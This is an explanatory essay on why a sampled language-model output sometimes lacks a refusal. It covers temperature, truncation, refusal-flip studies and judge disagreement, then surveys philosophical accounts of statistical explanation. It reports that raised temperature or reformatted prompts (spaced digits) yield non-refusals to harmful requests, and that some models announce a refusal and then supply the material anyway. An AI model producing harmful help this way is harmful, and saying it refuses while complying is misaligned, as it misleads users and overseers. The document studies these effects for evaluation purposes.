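# Explaining why a sampled language model output lacked a behaviour

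## How sampling makes a behaviour appear in some outputs and not in others

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, and in ordinary use it picks each piece partly at random. The same model may therefore produce two different texts when given the same request twice. Usually the texts differ only in wording, but the model's behaviour can differ too. For example, developers train models to decline requests for dangerous or improper help, but a model that declines a given request most of the time will occasionally answer it. People who test or operate these systems then want to know why that output lacked a refusal. This resembles an older question in the philosophy of science, where philosophers disagree about whether anything beyond the chance itself explains the outcome of a chance process.

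### From scores to a chosen token

Language models work with tokens: words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list, the vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. At each step the model takes in all the text so far and computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. A function with the name softmax turns them into probabilities:

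p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a number the model's operator chooses. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a toy example of a customer-support system with a vocabulary of four tokens, whose logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The same four logits give quite different probabilities at different temperatures.

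| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1.0 | T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token, and a high one spreads it more evenly across tokens. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so software normally treats "temperature 0" as greedy decoding, which means always choosing the highest-scoring token. Some companies no longer let users set the temperature. According to OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature a user sends. An error message in the developer forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* shows that one GPT-5 model accepts only a temperature of 1.

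Many systems also remove unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-p truncation ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest leading group whose probabilities add up to at least p, sets the rest to zero and rescales what remains. With p = 0.8 and the probabilities for temperature 1, it keeps the first two tokens (0.637 + 0.202 = 0.839), and their probabilities become 0.76 and 0.24. An older method, top-k, keeps a fixed number of tokens instead. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these methods, explains that top-k works less well because a fixed number is too strict when many continuations are plausible and too loose when only one or two are. If truncation removes the token that would have opened an answer instead of a refusal, no sample can begin with that token.

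A program then lays the probabilities end to end from 0 to 1, and a random number generator supplies a number in that range. The next token is the one whose stretch contains that number. In the toy case at temperature 1, "look up order" occupies the stretch from 0 to 0.637 and "escalate case" the stretch from there to 0.839, so a draw of 0.50 selects "look up order" and a draw of 0.70 selects "escalate case". At temperature 0.5, the same 0.70 would have selected "look up order". These random numbers are the sampling noise. A deterministic algorithm generates them from a starting number, the seed, so the same seed yields the same sequence of draws.

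Each chosen token joins the text, and the model computes new scores from the longer text, so one early draw can alter everything after it. In an invented example, the first token can only be "I'm", which can open a refusal and has probability 0.88, or "Here", which can open an answer and has probability 0.12. The model goes on to refuse 99% of the time after "I'm" and 24% of the time after "Here". The overall chance of a refusal is 0.88 × 0.99 + 0.12 × 0.24 = 0.90. A first draw of 0.87 selects "I'm" and makes a refusal nearly certain, while a first draw of 0.89 selects "Here" and makes a refusal unlikely.

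Real refusals depend heavily on their first few words. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) studied the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Under greedy decoding, it refused 91 of 100 harmful test prompts, and 87 of those refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". At temperature 2, 43% of the samples for the refused prompts departed from the greedy opening within four tokens, but about half of those still opened with a recognisable refusal in other words.

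### What counts as a refusal, and what counts as its absence

Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 10^94 different sequences, and a very large number of them would count as a refusal, so researchers need a rule for deciding which outputs count. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a behaviour as a yes-or-no property of an output, written as a function B that returns 1 if the output shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The probability of the behaviour for one prompt is the average of B over all the outputs the model might produce for that prompt, each weighted by how likely it is. There are too many outputs to list, so researchers estimate this probability by sampling many times and counting how often the behaviour appears.

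The judge is whatever computes B, which may be a person, a rule that searches for set phrases, or another language model with written instructions. When B stands for refusing, the refusal rate is the probability of B for a given prompt and settings. A non-occurrence is a case where one sample lacks a behaviour that the model had some probability of showing.

Suppose someone sends one prompt to one model 100 times at temperature 1, changing only the random numbers between calls. The judge finds a refusal in 90 outputs, so the estimated refusal rate is 0.90, though the true rate could easily be a few percentage points higher or lower. The other ten outputs are non-occurrences. Why did the model not refuse in a particular one of those ten?

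The label "did not refuse" gives little information about what the model wrote. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorted 3,200 responses to harmful prompts from 16 models into full compliance, partial compliance and non-compliance. It classified each response by what it provided rather than what it announced, because models sometimes declare a refusal and then supply the material anyway, or promise help and supply none. Of the responses, 17% complied fully and 4% partially. Other rubrics classify responses differently. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) has a separate label for non-responses, which are outputs that neither refuse nor answer. Its human raters and the judge disagreed most often over whether a text was a full response or a non-response. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) counts a reply that offers a safe alternative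 as a refusal. A stricter rubric might count the same reply as an evasion, which would lower the refusal rate with no change in the model.

Judges tend to agree on whether a response is a refusal, but much less on how to classify the responses that aren't. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when two judges always agree. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) reports that two judges reached a kappa of about 0.95 on refusal for responses from two models. On whether a response was unsafe compliance, their kappa was only 0.47 for one model and 0.21 for the other. So the ten non-refusals in the example may have little in common. One might be a complete answer, another a vague paragraph that avoids the topic, and a third gibberish from an unlucky draw. A good explanation of the gibberish would probably not explain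 the complete answer.

### How often refusals come and go

Safety tests have often sent each prompt once and taken the result as the model's response to it. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often the result changes with temperature and random seed. The study sent 876 harmful prompts from two public collections to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), which is small by current standards. Each model answered each prompt under 20 configurations, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for 70,080 responses in all. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Larsen counts a prompt as flipping if its labels are not all the same. The table gives the percentage of prompts that flipped, within each temperature and across all 20 configurations.

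| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 27.7 |

The headline range of 18 to 28% comes from the last column, which combines the effects of random sampling and of changing the temperature. The column for temperature 1.0 is a better guide for a case like the running example, where the settings don't change. Even that column probably understates how many prompts have mixed outcomes, because Larsen used only five seeds per setting. A prompt with a true refusal rate of 0.90 would produce five refusals in a row 59% of the time and so appear stable.

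Some of the flips are also mild, such as changes between refusal and partial compliance, which a reader might not regard as a change of decision. When Larsen merged partial compliance with compliance, the average flip rate across models fell from 24.9% to 17.8%. Merging it with refusal instead lowered the rate to 11.4%.

Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. Larsen gives each prompt a stability score, the share of its 20 responses that carry the most common label, and calls a prompt unstable if it scores below 0.8. The 112 copyright prompts averaged 0.568, and 89.3% of them were unstable, compared with 22% of prompts about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword, so these categories are approximate. Larsen suggests that training gives clear guidance on self-harm but leaves it unclear whether reproducing a song or a page of a novel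 does harm. That is plausible, but the labels may also contribute, because a summary in place of the lyrics, or two lines followed by an apology, doesn't fit any of the three labels well.

The judge is the study's weak point. Larsen had a second model, Llama 3.1 70B, label the responses of two of the four models, and the two judges agreed on 89.1% of them. The kappa was only moderate, at 0.62, because most responses are plain refusals, and two judges would often agree on those by chance. On the responses where both judges gave the same label, the flip rate was 17.5% instead of 26.8%, so most of the instability remained. Larsen cautions that the gap does not measure the judges' error, since dropping the disputed responses also drops real borderline behaviour.

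Newer models show the same pattern, at least at high temperature. Howard and colleagues tested seven models, including Qwen3.8-27B and three from the Gemma 4 family, and drew ten samples at temperature 2 for every prompt that the model refused under greedy decoding. Depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of those prompts yielded at least one coherent non-refusal. Temperature 2 is well above ordinary settings, so these figures show that sampling can produce non-refusals, but not how often a typical user would see them.

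### Why two outputs can differ

Sampling noise is the obvious reason why one output refuses and another does not, but three other things can produce the same appearance.

Rounding is one reason outputs can differ even at temperature 0. Servers process many requests together, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how the grouping changes the order in which they add numbers. This changes the rounding, which can be enough to change the top-scoring token. In Larsen's data, Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the same text under all five seeds at temperature 0 for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6%.

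The judge can also label identical texts differently. Qwen 2.5 produced five identical responses to 154 prompts at temperature 0, and for nine of those prompts the judge still gave mixed labels. At least nine of that model's 81 flips at temperature 0 therefore came from the judge rather than the model. In the running example, the sample might be a refusal that the judge mislabelled, so the easiest first step is to read it.

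Finally, the prompts may have differed, and even small differences can matter a great deal. In *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 refused none of the requests that contained forty digits in compact form and 44% of those with the same digits separated by spaces. Users cannot see some differences, because companies add their own instructions. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked commercial models to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs through its public website and in none through the programming interface. That split is too clean to attribute to chance, so something about the two set-ups differed. The results for GPT-5.1 Chat are harder to explain. Through the programming interface at temperature 0, it refused in 6 of 20 runs in November 2025 and in 3 of 20 the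 following February, and people outside the company cannot tell whether arithmetic, hidden changes or something else was responsible.

Some refusals are not sampled from the model. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that 266 of the 305 refusals on one set of medical questions contained no text, which suggests that a filter blocked those requests before the model wrote anything. The running example concerns refusals that the model writes itself.

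Now suppose the investigator has established that all 100 runs used the same prompt, including the hidden instructions, and the same arithmetic. A careful reader has also confirmed that the sample really does answer the request. Howard and colleagues could predict almost perfectly, from the model's internal state just before the first token of the response, whether its greedy response to a prompt would be a refusal. But that state was the same in the 90 runs that ended in a refusal and the ten that did not, as were the weights, temperature and truncation. Together these factors give every sample the same refusal probability, about 0.90. Given everything fixed before sampling, does anything else explain why this sample did not refuse?

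## Whether a probability can explain a single outcome

Only the refusal probability itself is left to cite. A statistical explanation is an attempt to explain an outcome by stating how probable it was, and philosophers of science have argued since the 1960s about whether and when such explanations succeed. Some accept only high probabilities, so a 0.90 probability of refusal could explain a refusal, but a 0.10 probability of answering could not explain an answer. Others think a low probability explains just as well as a high one. Woodward (2025), in *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation*, calls the first view elitist and the second egalitarian, following the philosopher Michael Strevens.

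Many of the examples in this debate come from radioactive decay. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, nothing beforehand determines whether an atom will decay, whereas the random seed does determine what a language model writes. The comparison therefore works only if one treats the sampling noise as chance, which is natural for anyone who neither sees nor controls it.

### Hempel's demand for a high probability

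Carl Hempel, whose work set the terms of the debate, thought an explanation shows why we should have expected an event, given the laws of nature and the circumstances. Sometimes the event follows with certainty. For example, all sodium salts turn a flame yellow and this crystal is a sodium salt, so it turned the flame yellow. *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness in Probabilistic Explanation* (Hempel, 1968) extends the idea to statistical laws. In this inductive-statistical model, the first premise is a law, p(G, F) = r, which means that things of kind F have the feature G with probability r. The second premise is that a particular thing, i, is an F. The conclusion is that i is G, which the premises support with strength r but do not prove.

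In the running example, F means "is a sample from this model for this prompt at these settings", G means "is a refusal", and r is 0.90. Hempel counts the argument as an explanation only if r is close to 1, but sets no single threshold. Presumably 0.90 is close enough, since one of Hempel's own illustrations uses 0.9. So each of the 90 refusals has an explanation. The ten non-refusals have none on Hempel's account, because the same premises support those outcomes with a strength of only 0.10.

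Hempel saw a difficulty even for high probabilities. Suppose Jones has caught the malaria parasite, and 90% of people who catch it develop malaria. Jones also carries one copy of the sickle-cell gene, and 95% of carriers do not develop malaria. If Jones falls ill, the infection and the 90% figure explain the illness with a strength of 0.9. If Jones stays well, the gene and the 95% figure explain that with a strength of 0.95. Since true premises were available to explain either outcome, the explanation hardly shows that anyone should have expected the actual one.

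The remedy is the requirement of maximal specificity. An argument that places a case in class F explains the outcome only if the probability stays the same in every narrower class to which the known facts assign the case. Jones belongs to the narrower class of infected carriers, of whom 95% stay well. The argument from infection alone therefore fails, because its figure of 0.9 doesn't hold in that class, while the argument from the gene meets the requirement. The requirement exempts probabilities that follow from mathematics alone, since otherwise one could always put a non-refusing sample into the class of samples that did not refuse, where the probability of not refusing is trivially 1.

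How the rule applies to a language model depends on what the investigator knows. In the invented example with two possible first tokens, a sample that began with "Here" had a 76% chance of not refusing, so an investigator who has read the first token must use that figure instead of 10%. It may still be too low for Hempel, but taking a few more tokens into account would probably raise it enough to explain the non-refusal. This mostly shifts the problem to the first token, because "Here" had only a 12% chance, and by the same standard nothing explains why the sample began that way. If the investigator may cite only what was fixed before sampling, all 100 samples fall into the same class and the figure stays at 10%.

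### Jeffrey and Salmon on improbable outcomes

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that a statistical explanation is not an argument for expecting the outcome. People who ask for an explanation usually know what happened already, so they need no further reason to believe it, but they don't understand the process that produced it. *Probable Explanation* (Mellor, 1976) quotes Jeffrey's example of ten coin tosses that all land tails, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. In Jeffrey's view, someone who knows that the process is random, and knows the law that governs it, knows all there is to know about why the ten tails came up. He held that the same information would have explained a mixture of heads and tails equally well, and that the two explanations would differ only in a closing remark about whether the outcome was probable or improbable.

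In the running example, all 100 samples therefore have the same explanation, which is that the model draws its tokens at random in a way that leads to a refusal 90% of the time. Jeffrey made an exception for outcomes so probable that one could treat them as certain in any decision, and he accepted Hempel's kind of argument as an explanation of those. A refusal rate of 90% is far too low for this exception.

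Wesley Salmon (1971) raised a different objection to Hempel's model in *Statistical Explanation*, showing that a high probability is not enough to explain an outcome. In his example, a man takes vitamin C and recovers from a cold within a week. Almost all colds clear up within a week of taking vitamin C, so his recovery was highly probable given the vitamin. But almost all colds clear up within a week anyway, so the vitamin does not explain the recovery. Similarly, if 90% of samples drawn for this prompt are refusals on Tuesdays and on every other day, the fact that a sample was drawn on a Tuesday does not help explain why it was a refusal.

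Salmon therefore builds the explanation from the factors that change the probability. In this statistical-relevance model, the question is why some x that belongs to a general class A has the feature B. The answer divides A into subclasses C1 to Cn and gives the probability of B in each:

P(B | A and C1) = p1, …, P(B | A and Cn) = pn

The explanation then states which subclass x belongs to. No two subclasses may have the same probability, which rules out irrelevant divisions. Each subclass must also be homogeneous, meaning that it can't be divided further in a relevant way. Unlike Hempel, Salmon requires the subclasses to be homogeneous in fact, not merely as far as anyone knows.

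This model of explanation does not require the final probability to be high, or even higher than it was at the start. Salmon describes a game in which players use two bent pennies equally often. One lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, so half of all tosses land heads. If a toss lands heads, learning that the player used the second penny lowers the probability of that result from 0.5 to 0.1, but Salmon still counts this as an explanation. The same can happen with two prompts that users send equally often, one of which the language model refuses 90% of the time and the other 10%. If an investigator finds an answer in the log and traces it to the prompt that is usually refused, the investigator has all the relevant facts, and they lower the probability of an answer from 0.5 to 0.1.

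That result seems odd only if an explanation must make its outcome less surprising. Salmon calls it "a peculiar prejudice" to think that improbable events are inexplicable in principle. The correct explanation for the one sample in ten is that it was an improbable event of a kind that happens with a definite frequency.

Salmon's model is useful for deciding which facts belong in an explanation. It is less satisfying as an account of what we learn from one, since a list of probabilities for different classes of prompt could be complete and accurate but include nothing about how a language model works.

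### Railton's chance mechanism

Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, treats the mechanism as central to explanation. His main example is the decay of a single uranium-238 atom, in which the nucleus emits a cluster of particles called an alpha particle. Such atoms last 6.5 billion years on average, so the probability that a given atom will decay within the next second is about 5 in a billion billion. If one does decay in that second, Railton explains the decay in four steps.

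1. Derive a law from physical theory. The alpha particle has an energy of about 4.2 million electronvolts, and the barrier around the nucleus is about 24 million electronvolts high. Classical physics forbids the particle to cross. Quantum mechanics gives it a small chance of getting through, and from this physicists can calculate a decay constant, λ. The law is that every undisturbed uranium-238 nucleus has a probability of 1 − exp(−λt) of emitting an alpha particle in any period of length t.
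2. State the relevant facts about the case. This was a uranium-238 nucleus, and no outside radiation disturbed it.
3. Deduce that this nucleus had that probability of decaying in the period in question.
4. Add, in parentheses, that it did decay.

The first three steps are an ordinary deduction, but they establish only the probability of the decay. The fourth step does not follow from them. Railton thinks it should not, because a decay that could be deduced from the law and the facts would not have happened by chance. He considers the explanation complete once it shows why the decay was possible, how probable it was and what mechanism produced it, and adds that the decay occurred.

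A reader might object that Railton's account explains the probability of the decay and then just repeats that the decay occurred. Railton partly concedes this, since without the parenthetic remark that the decay occurred, the argument would explain only the probability. The remark is meant to convey that the decay came about as the realisation of that particular possibility. Perhaps the main point on which Railton's critics disagree with him is whether this is enough to explain the decay itself.

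The four steps fit a language model quite well. The mechanism is token-by-token sampling, which together with the weights, the prompt and the settings implies a definite refusal probability. The third step assigns this sample a 0.90 probability of refusing, and the fourth step is the fact that it did not refuse. The explanation for a sample that refused differs only in the fourth step. In practice nobody can carry out the first step exactly, so researchers estimate the refusal probability by sampling.

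In *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, Railton (1981) allows that a statement can be explanatory even if it conveys only part of the complete account. Explanations in practice rarely include every step. "The model answers this prompt in about 10% of samples, and this was one of them" conveys more than "The atom was unstable", though much less than an account of how the weights produce that rate.

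Railton applies his model of explanation only to processes that are truly indeterministic, and denies that chance can explain what did not happen by chance. Taken literally, this restriction excludes a sampler that runs from a seed.

Within that limit, Railton has a strong argument against Hempel. Suppose a wheel of fortune has 99 red stops and one black stop. On Hempel's model, we can explain why the wheel stops on red but not why it stops on black, although the wheel works the same way both times. Each individual red stop also has a probability of only 1 in 100, so Hempel can't explain why the wheel stopped at that particular one. The problem is much more extreme for language models, because the probability of a refusal may be 0.90 while the probability of any particular long refusal, word for word, is usually minute. Hempel could explain why the text was a refusal but not why it was that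 text. Railton also asks why Jeffrey should exempt near-certain outcomes, if explaining means understanding the process whatever the result.

Egalitarians must also accept that something can help explain an event it made less likely. In an example from Railton, a gardener sprays milkweed with a herbicide that lowers each plant's chance of surviving the next day from 0.9999 to 0.05, and one plant survives. Railton counts the spraying as part of the explanation of its survival, because the explanation must give the plant's actual chance of surviving, and the spraying is why that chance was 0.05. He would not call the spraying a cause of the survival. Similarly, safety training in the running example probably made an answer to the prompt much less likely, but by Railton's reasoning it still belongs in the explanation of why one sample contained an answer.

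### Mellor's defence of high probability

Mellor agrees with Jeffrey and Salmon that an explanation is not an argument for believing that something happened, and that it must include every relevant fact, even those that lower the probability. But he rejects their conclusion that the size of the probability doesn't matter.

He starts from the premise that people ask why something happened when, as far as they know, it might not have. A deterministic explanation answers them by showing that, given its causes, the event had to happen. When no such explanation is available, a high probability can at least give a partial answer, by showing that the event was unlikely not to happen. A low probability leaves most of the question unanswered.

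Mellor adds a test that any account of explanation should pass. Nothing explains an outcome if it would have explained the opposite outcome just as well. Deductive explanations pass because true premises cannot imply both a statement and its denial. Jeffrey's account fails because it explicitly allows such explanations. Mellor's own account passes if it requires the outcome's probability to exceed one half, since an outcome and its opposite cannot both have a probability that high.

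On this view, the 0.90 probability of refusal explains why a sample refused, but nothing explains why any of the other ten did not. An investigator may know everything relevant about one of those ten and still be unable to explain it. Mellor's point is that a lack of explanation does not become satisfactory because it is unavoidable.

Mellor can also reply to the point about the wheel, because he holds that people always explain some fact about an event, never the event as a whole. If ten tosses of a fair coin all land tails, the coin's fairness explains why they did not all land heads, which was very likely, but not why they all landed tails. So one can explain why a text was a refusal without being able to explain its exact wording. This view is consistent, but it means that most facts about any sampled text have no explanation.

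Mellor allows that improbable events can be explained in a weaker sense. Heavy smoking helps to explain a case of lung cancer because it makes the cancer much more likely, even though most smokers never get it. Suppose the prompt in the running example opens by saying the user is a doctor, and without this opening the model would answer in only 1% of samples. The opening raises the probability of an answer from 1% to 10%, so it helps to explain the answer, although the answer is still not well explained.

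Mellor and Railton therefore disagree about factors that lower a probability. Mellor discusses an example from the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright, in which a spray makes 80% of poison oak plants lose their leaves. Cartwright and Mellor agree that the spray explains why one plant lost its leaves but doesn't explain why another kept them. Railton says the reverse about the milkweed example, which has the same structure. Ordinary usage seems to favour Mellor, since it would be strange to say that a model answered a harmful request because developers had trained it to refuse. But leaving the training out would also be misleading, because the low probability would then be unexplained. Perhaps it is best to say that the training explains why the answer was rare, and that the answer happened despite the training.

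In *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, a history of this debate, Salmon traces the disagreement to three ideas of what an explanation is for. Hempel wants grounds for expecting the event, Mellor wants to see that it had to happen, and Salmon and Railton want to see how it fits into the patterns and mechanisms of the world. In a deterministic world, laws and circumstances that made an event certain would satisfy all three. The three ideas can't all be satisfied when a lawful process has an improbable result. An answer with a probability of 0.10, for example, fits the known workings of the model, but there were no good grounds for expecting it.

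Salmon also doubts that necessity comes in degrees, as Mellor's argument seems to require. He objects that any measure of partial necessity would rest on an arbitrary choice of starting probabilities. This objection is weaker for a language model, whose probabilities follow from its weights and settings. But the doubt about degrees of necessity remains, since even a refusal with a probability of 0.90 did not have to happen. If explaining an outcome means showing that it had to happen, the 90 refusals may be no more explainable than the ten answers.

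### Do higher probabilities explain better?

A compromise view is that any correct probability explains an outcome to some degree, and a higher one explains it better. Woodward attributes this view, called moderate elitism, to Strevens (2000), *Do Large Probabilities Explain Better?*. Strevens argues from the practice of statistical physics, where scientists do seem to care about the size of a probability. In a typical case, the theory makes it overwhelmingly probable that a gas released in one corner of a box will spread through the box, and physicists regard this as explaining why it does. They would hardly be satisfied with a theory that gave spreading a probability of 1%. In the running example, moderate elitism implies that the refusals have a fairly good explanation and the ten answers a poor one.

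Clatterbuck (2020), in *A Defense of Low-Probability Scientific Explanations*, replies that biology is a better place to test elitism, and that biologists favoured theories because they gave outcomes the correct probabilities, whether or not these were high. For example, each seed from a cross between two hybrid pea plants has a 1 in 4 chance of being wrinkled. In one of Gregor Mendel's experiments, 1,850 of 7,324 seeds were wrinkled, which is close to a quarter. A theory that put the chance at 9 in 10 would have made each wrinkled seed more probable, but it would have been wrong. It would also be strange to say that Mendel's theory explains the round seeds but not the wrinkled ones, since it attributes both to the same shuffling of inherited factors.

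The same is true of the running example. A refusal rate of 0.99 would make each of the 90 refusals more probable than a rate of 0.90 does. But the chance of exactly 90 refusals in 100 samples is about 7 in 100 million at 0.99, and about 13% at 0.90. So it would be a plain mistake to prefer 0.99 because it makes each refusal more probable.

Both sides also appeal to a supposed link between explanation and evidence. In one elitist argument, as Woodward reconstructs it, someone tests the hypothesis that a coin lands heads 70% of the time by tossing it once. Heads seems to support the hypothesis and tails to count against it. If a hypothesis gains support from the results it explains, it would be odd for this one to explain tails just as well as heads, because then tails would support it too. In the egalitarian argument, the coin is tossed 1,000 times and lands heads exactly 700 times. This is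 excellent evidence for the hypothesis, even though the hypothesis gives that count a probability of only 0.0275. If evidence supports only the hypotheses that explain it, then a hypothesis can explain a result it makes improbable.

Neither argument settles much about a single output. As Woodward points out, one toss is very weak evidence about a coin. One sample is equally weak evidence about a refusal rate. The egalitarian argument shows that scientists should want correct probabilities, but an elitist can agree and still maintain that a correct low probability explains its outcome badly. Someone can be sure from thousands of samples that the refusal rate is 0.90 and still wonder whether that rate explains why the model answered in this sample.

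### Hicks and Wilson: the setup explains, the chance mediates

All of these philosophers ask how large a probability must be to explain an outcome. In *How chance explains*, Hicks and Wilson (2021) first ask whether the probability is what explains it. They distinguish three views of what explains the outcome of a chance process: nothing, the chance, or the setup that produced the outcome. They defend the third.

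When someone tosses a fair coin and it lands heads, the toss explains the heads, and the 50% chance explains why the toss explains the heads. Hicks and Wilson call this the mediator view, because the chance connects the setup (whatever has the chance of producing the outcome, here the toss) to the outcome without being a second explanation. Their two main reasons are that causes are events, whereas a chance is a fact about what might happen, and that chances depend on setups, so counting both as explanations would mean counting the same influence twice.

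The second reason carries over well to language models. A refusal probability of 0.90 follows from the weights, the prompt, the temperature and the judge's standard for a refusal. Nobody could change it without changing at least one of these, so it is not a separate cause acting alongside them. Someone who says the model answered "because there was a 10% chance" leaves out everything that produced the 10%.

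Hicks and Wilson apply their view to every outcome, however improbable. Their example is an atom of bohrium, an element so unstable that an atom is almost certain to decay within a few hours. They hold that the way the atom was prepared explains the outcome, whether it decays or, by some fluke, survives. They admit that it sounds implausible to explain survival this way, but reply that the preparation at least made survival possible, and that there may be nothing more to explain it. They deny that the preparation explains why the atom survived rather than decayed, which they treat as a different question.

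Hicks and Wilson call an explanation "full" only if it guarantees the outcome, so the model, prompt and settings only partially explain each refusal and each answer. No further event would complete the explanation if the process is fundamentally chancy. But if the chances are a coarse description of a deterministic process, Hicks and Wilson think the deterministic account is a full explanation.

The mediator view does not settle the earlier dispute between Mellor and Railton. Hicks and Wilson try not to commit to a theory of causation, and they note that on some theories the setup consists only of what raised the chance of the outcome. Safety training would then be part of the setup for a refusal but not for an answer, which agrees with Mellor. On other theories the setup is the whole physical system, including the training, and Railton is right.

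### Where the dispute is only about a word

Much of the disagreement over the one sample in ten is about what to call facts that nobody disputes. The model, prompt and settings gave an answer a probability of 0.10, nothing else that was fixed before sampling made an answer more likely, and the model answered. Railton calls this a complete explanation. Hicks and Wilson call the setup a partial explanation, and describe the choice between "partial" and "full" as largely a matter of terminology. Jeffrey thought it strained to say we know why such an outcome occurred, and preferred to say we understand the process. Mellor rejects the word "explanation" but does not suggest that anyone could find out more. Switching from one of these views to another would give an investigator no reason to run a different experiment.

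Other disagreements have practical consequences. An investigator who follows Hempel could cite any true generalisation with a high enough probability, including the one about Tuesdays, while one who follows Salmon would have to check whether the refusal rate is different on that day. Hempel and Salmon also disagree about whether an explanation's correctness can depend on what the investigator knows, which matters when someone discovers a hidden instruction in half of the prompts.

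Mellor's test is harder to classify. If an explanation must favour what happened over what did not, no description of the setup can explain an answer that the setup made unlikely, whatever one calls it. As Mellor applies the test, the setup can explain the 90 refusals because it made them likely. Woodward denies that any probability short of certainty explains a single outcome, and so would reject even this explanation.

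## Woodward's argument that single chance outcomes have no statistical explanation

Elitists and egalitarians disagree about how probable an outcome must be before its probability explains it. Woodward thinks both sides are wrong. He argues that stating the probability of a single outcome never explains that outcome, and he lists Philip Kitcher, John Watkins and himself among the few who have held this position. He posted a first version of the paper in October 2022, and the published version appeared online in November 2025 and in print in 2026.

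Woodward rejects any argument of Hempel's form, whether the probability is high or low. For example, someone might try to explain why a sample did not refuse by saying that all samples for the prompt have a 0.10 probability of not refusing, and that this is one of those samples.

1. An explanation cites something that made a difference to the outcome. If that thing had been different, the outcome would have been different too.
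2. The probability of an outcome does not make a difference to it in this way.
3. So stating the probability does not explain the outcome.

In Woodward's view, theories such as quantum mechanics explain the probabilities of outcomes, but not the outcomes themselves.

### What the outcome has to depend on

The first premise is the dependency account of explanation. Woodward holds that X explains Y only if there is a true statement of the form "if X had been different in such and such a way, Y would have been different". The imagined change must be an intervention, which alters X directly and affects other things only through X. For example, a log file that records a refusal is excellent evidence that the model refused, but it doesn't explain the refusal, because editing the file would not change what the model had written. X need not guarantee Y, so the account allows for causes that only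 sometimes produce their effects.

His example of a good explanation in a probabilistic theory resembles Railton's uranium nucleus. A particle with mass m and energy E meets a barrier of width 2a and a height V greater than E. The Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, gives it approximately this probability of getting through, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant:

|T|² ≈ exp(−4a √(2m(V − E)) / ħ)

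For an electron whose energy is 1 electronvolt below the top of the barrier, the formula gives a crossing probability of about 0.006 if the barrier is half a nanometre wide and about 0.00004 if it is one nanometre wide. We can therefore use the formula to calculate how the probability would have differed with a wider barrier, a heavier particle or more energy. This meets the condition when Y is the probability of crossing. Woodward accepts calculations of this kind, but denies that Railton's added remark makes them explanations of the decay itself.

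The second premise is that the statement is false when the probability takes the place of X. "If the probability of decay had been different, this atom would not have decayed" is not true, because atoms with a lower probability of decay also decay sometimes. Similarly, we can't say that this sample would have been a refusal if the refusal rate had been 0.95 instead of 0.90, since a model with a rate of 0.95 still answers in one sample out of 20.

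Woodward extends the point to probabilities of 0 and 1. In standard mathematics, a spinner stops at some exact angle although each exact angle has probability 0. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Postscripts to "Causation"* (1986), calls the 0 a rounding error, because the chance of each angle is infinitesimal and "zero chance is no chance". A language model chooses from a finite list of tokens and never picks one with probability 0, so Lewis's principle holds here. If the refusal probability had been exactly 1, the sample would have been a refusal. But this implies only that an answer was possible, and Woodward thinks that an event's possibility doesn't explain why it happened. He also doubts that anyone can intervene on a probability, as opposed to the things that determine it, such as the distribution of mass in a coin. He admits that he can't make this doubt precise.

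One suggestion is to weaken the condition, so that Y depends on X if Y *might* not have happened without X. The decay would then depend on its probability, because the atom might not have decayed if the probability had been different. Woodward's reply, which seems decisive, is that almost anything would then count as a dependence. If it had not been sunny in Shanghai, a certain atom in Los Angeles might not have decayed, because there was always some chance that it wouldn't. By the same reasoning, the absence of a refusal in a sample drawn on a Tuesday would depend on the day, because a sample drawn on a Wednesday might have been a refusal.

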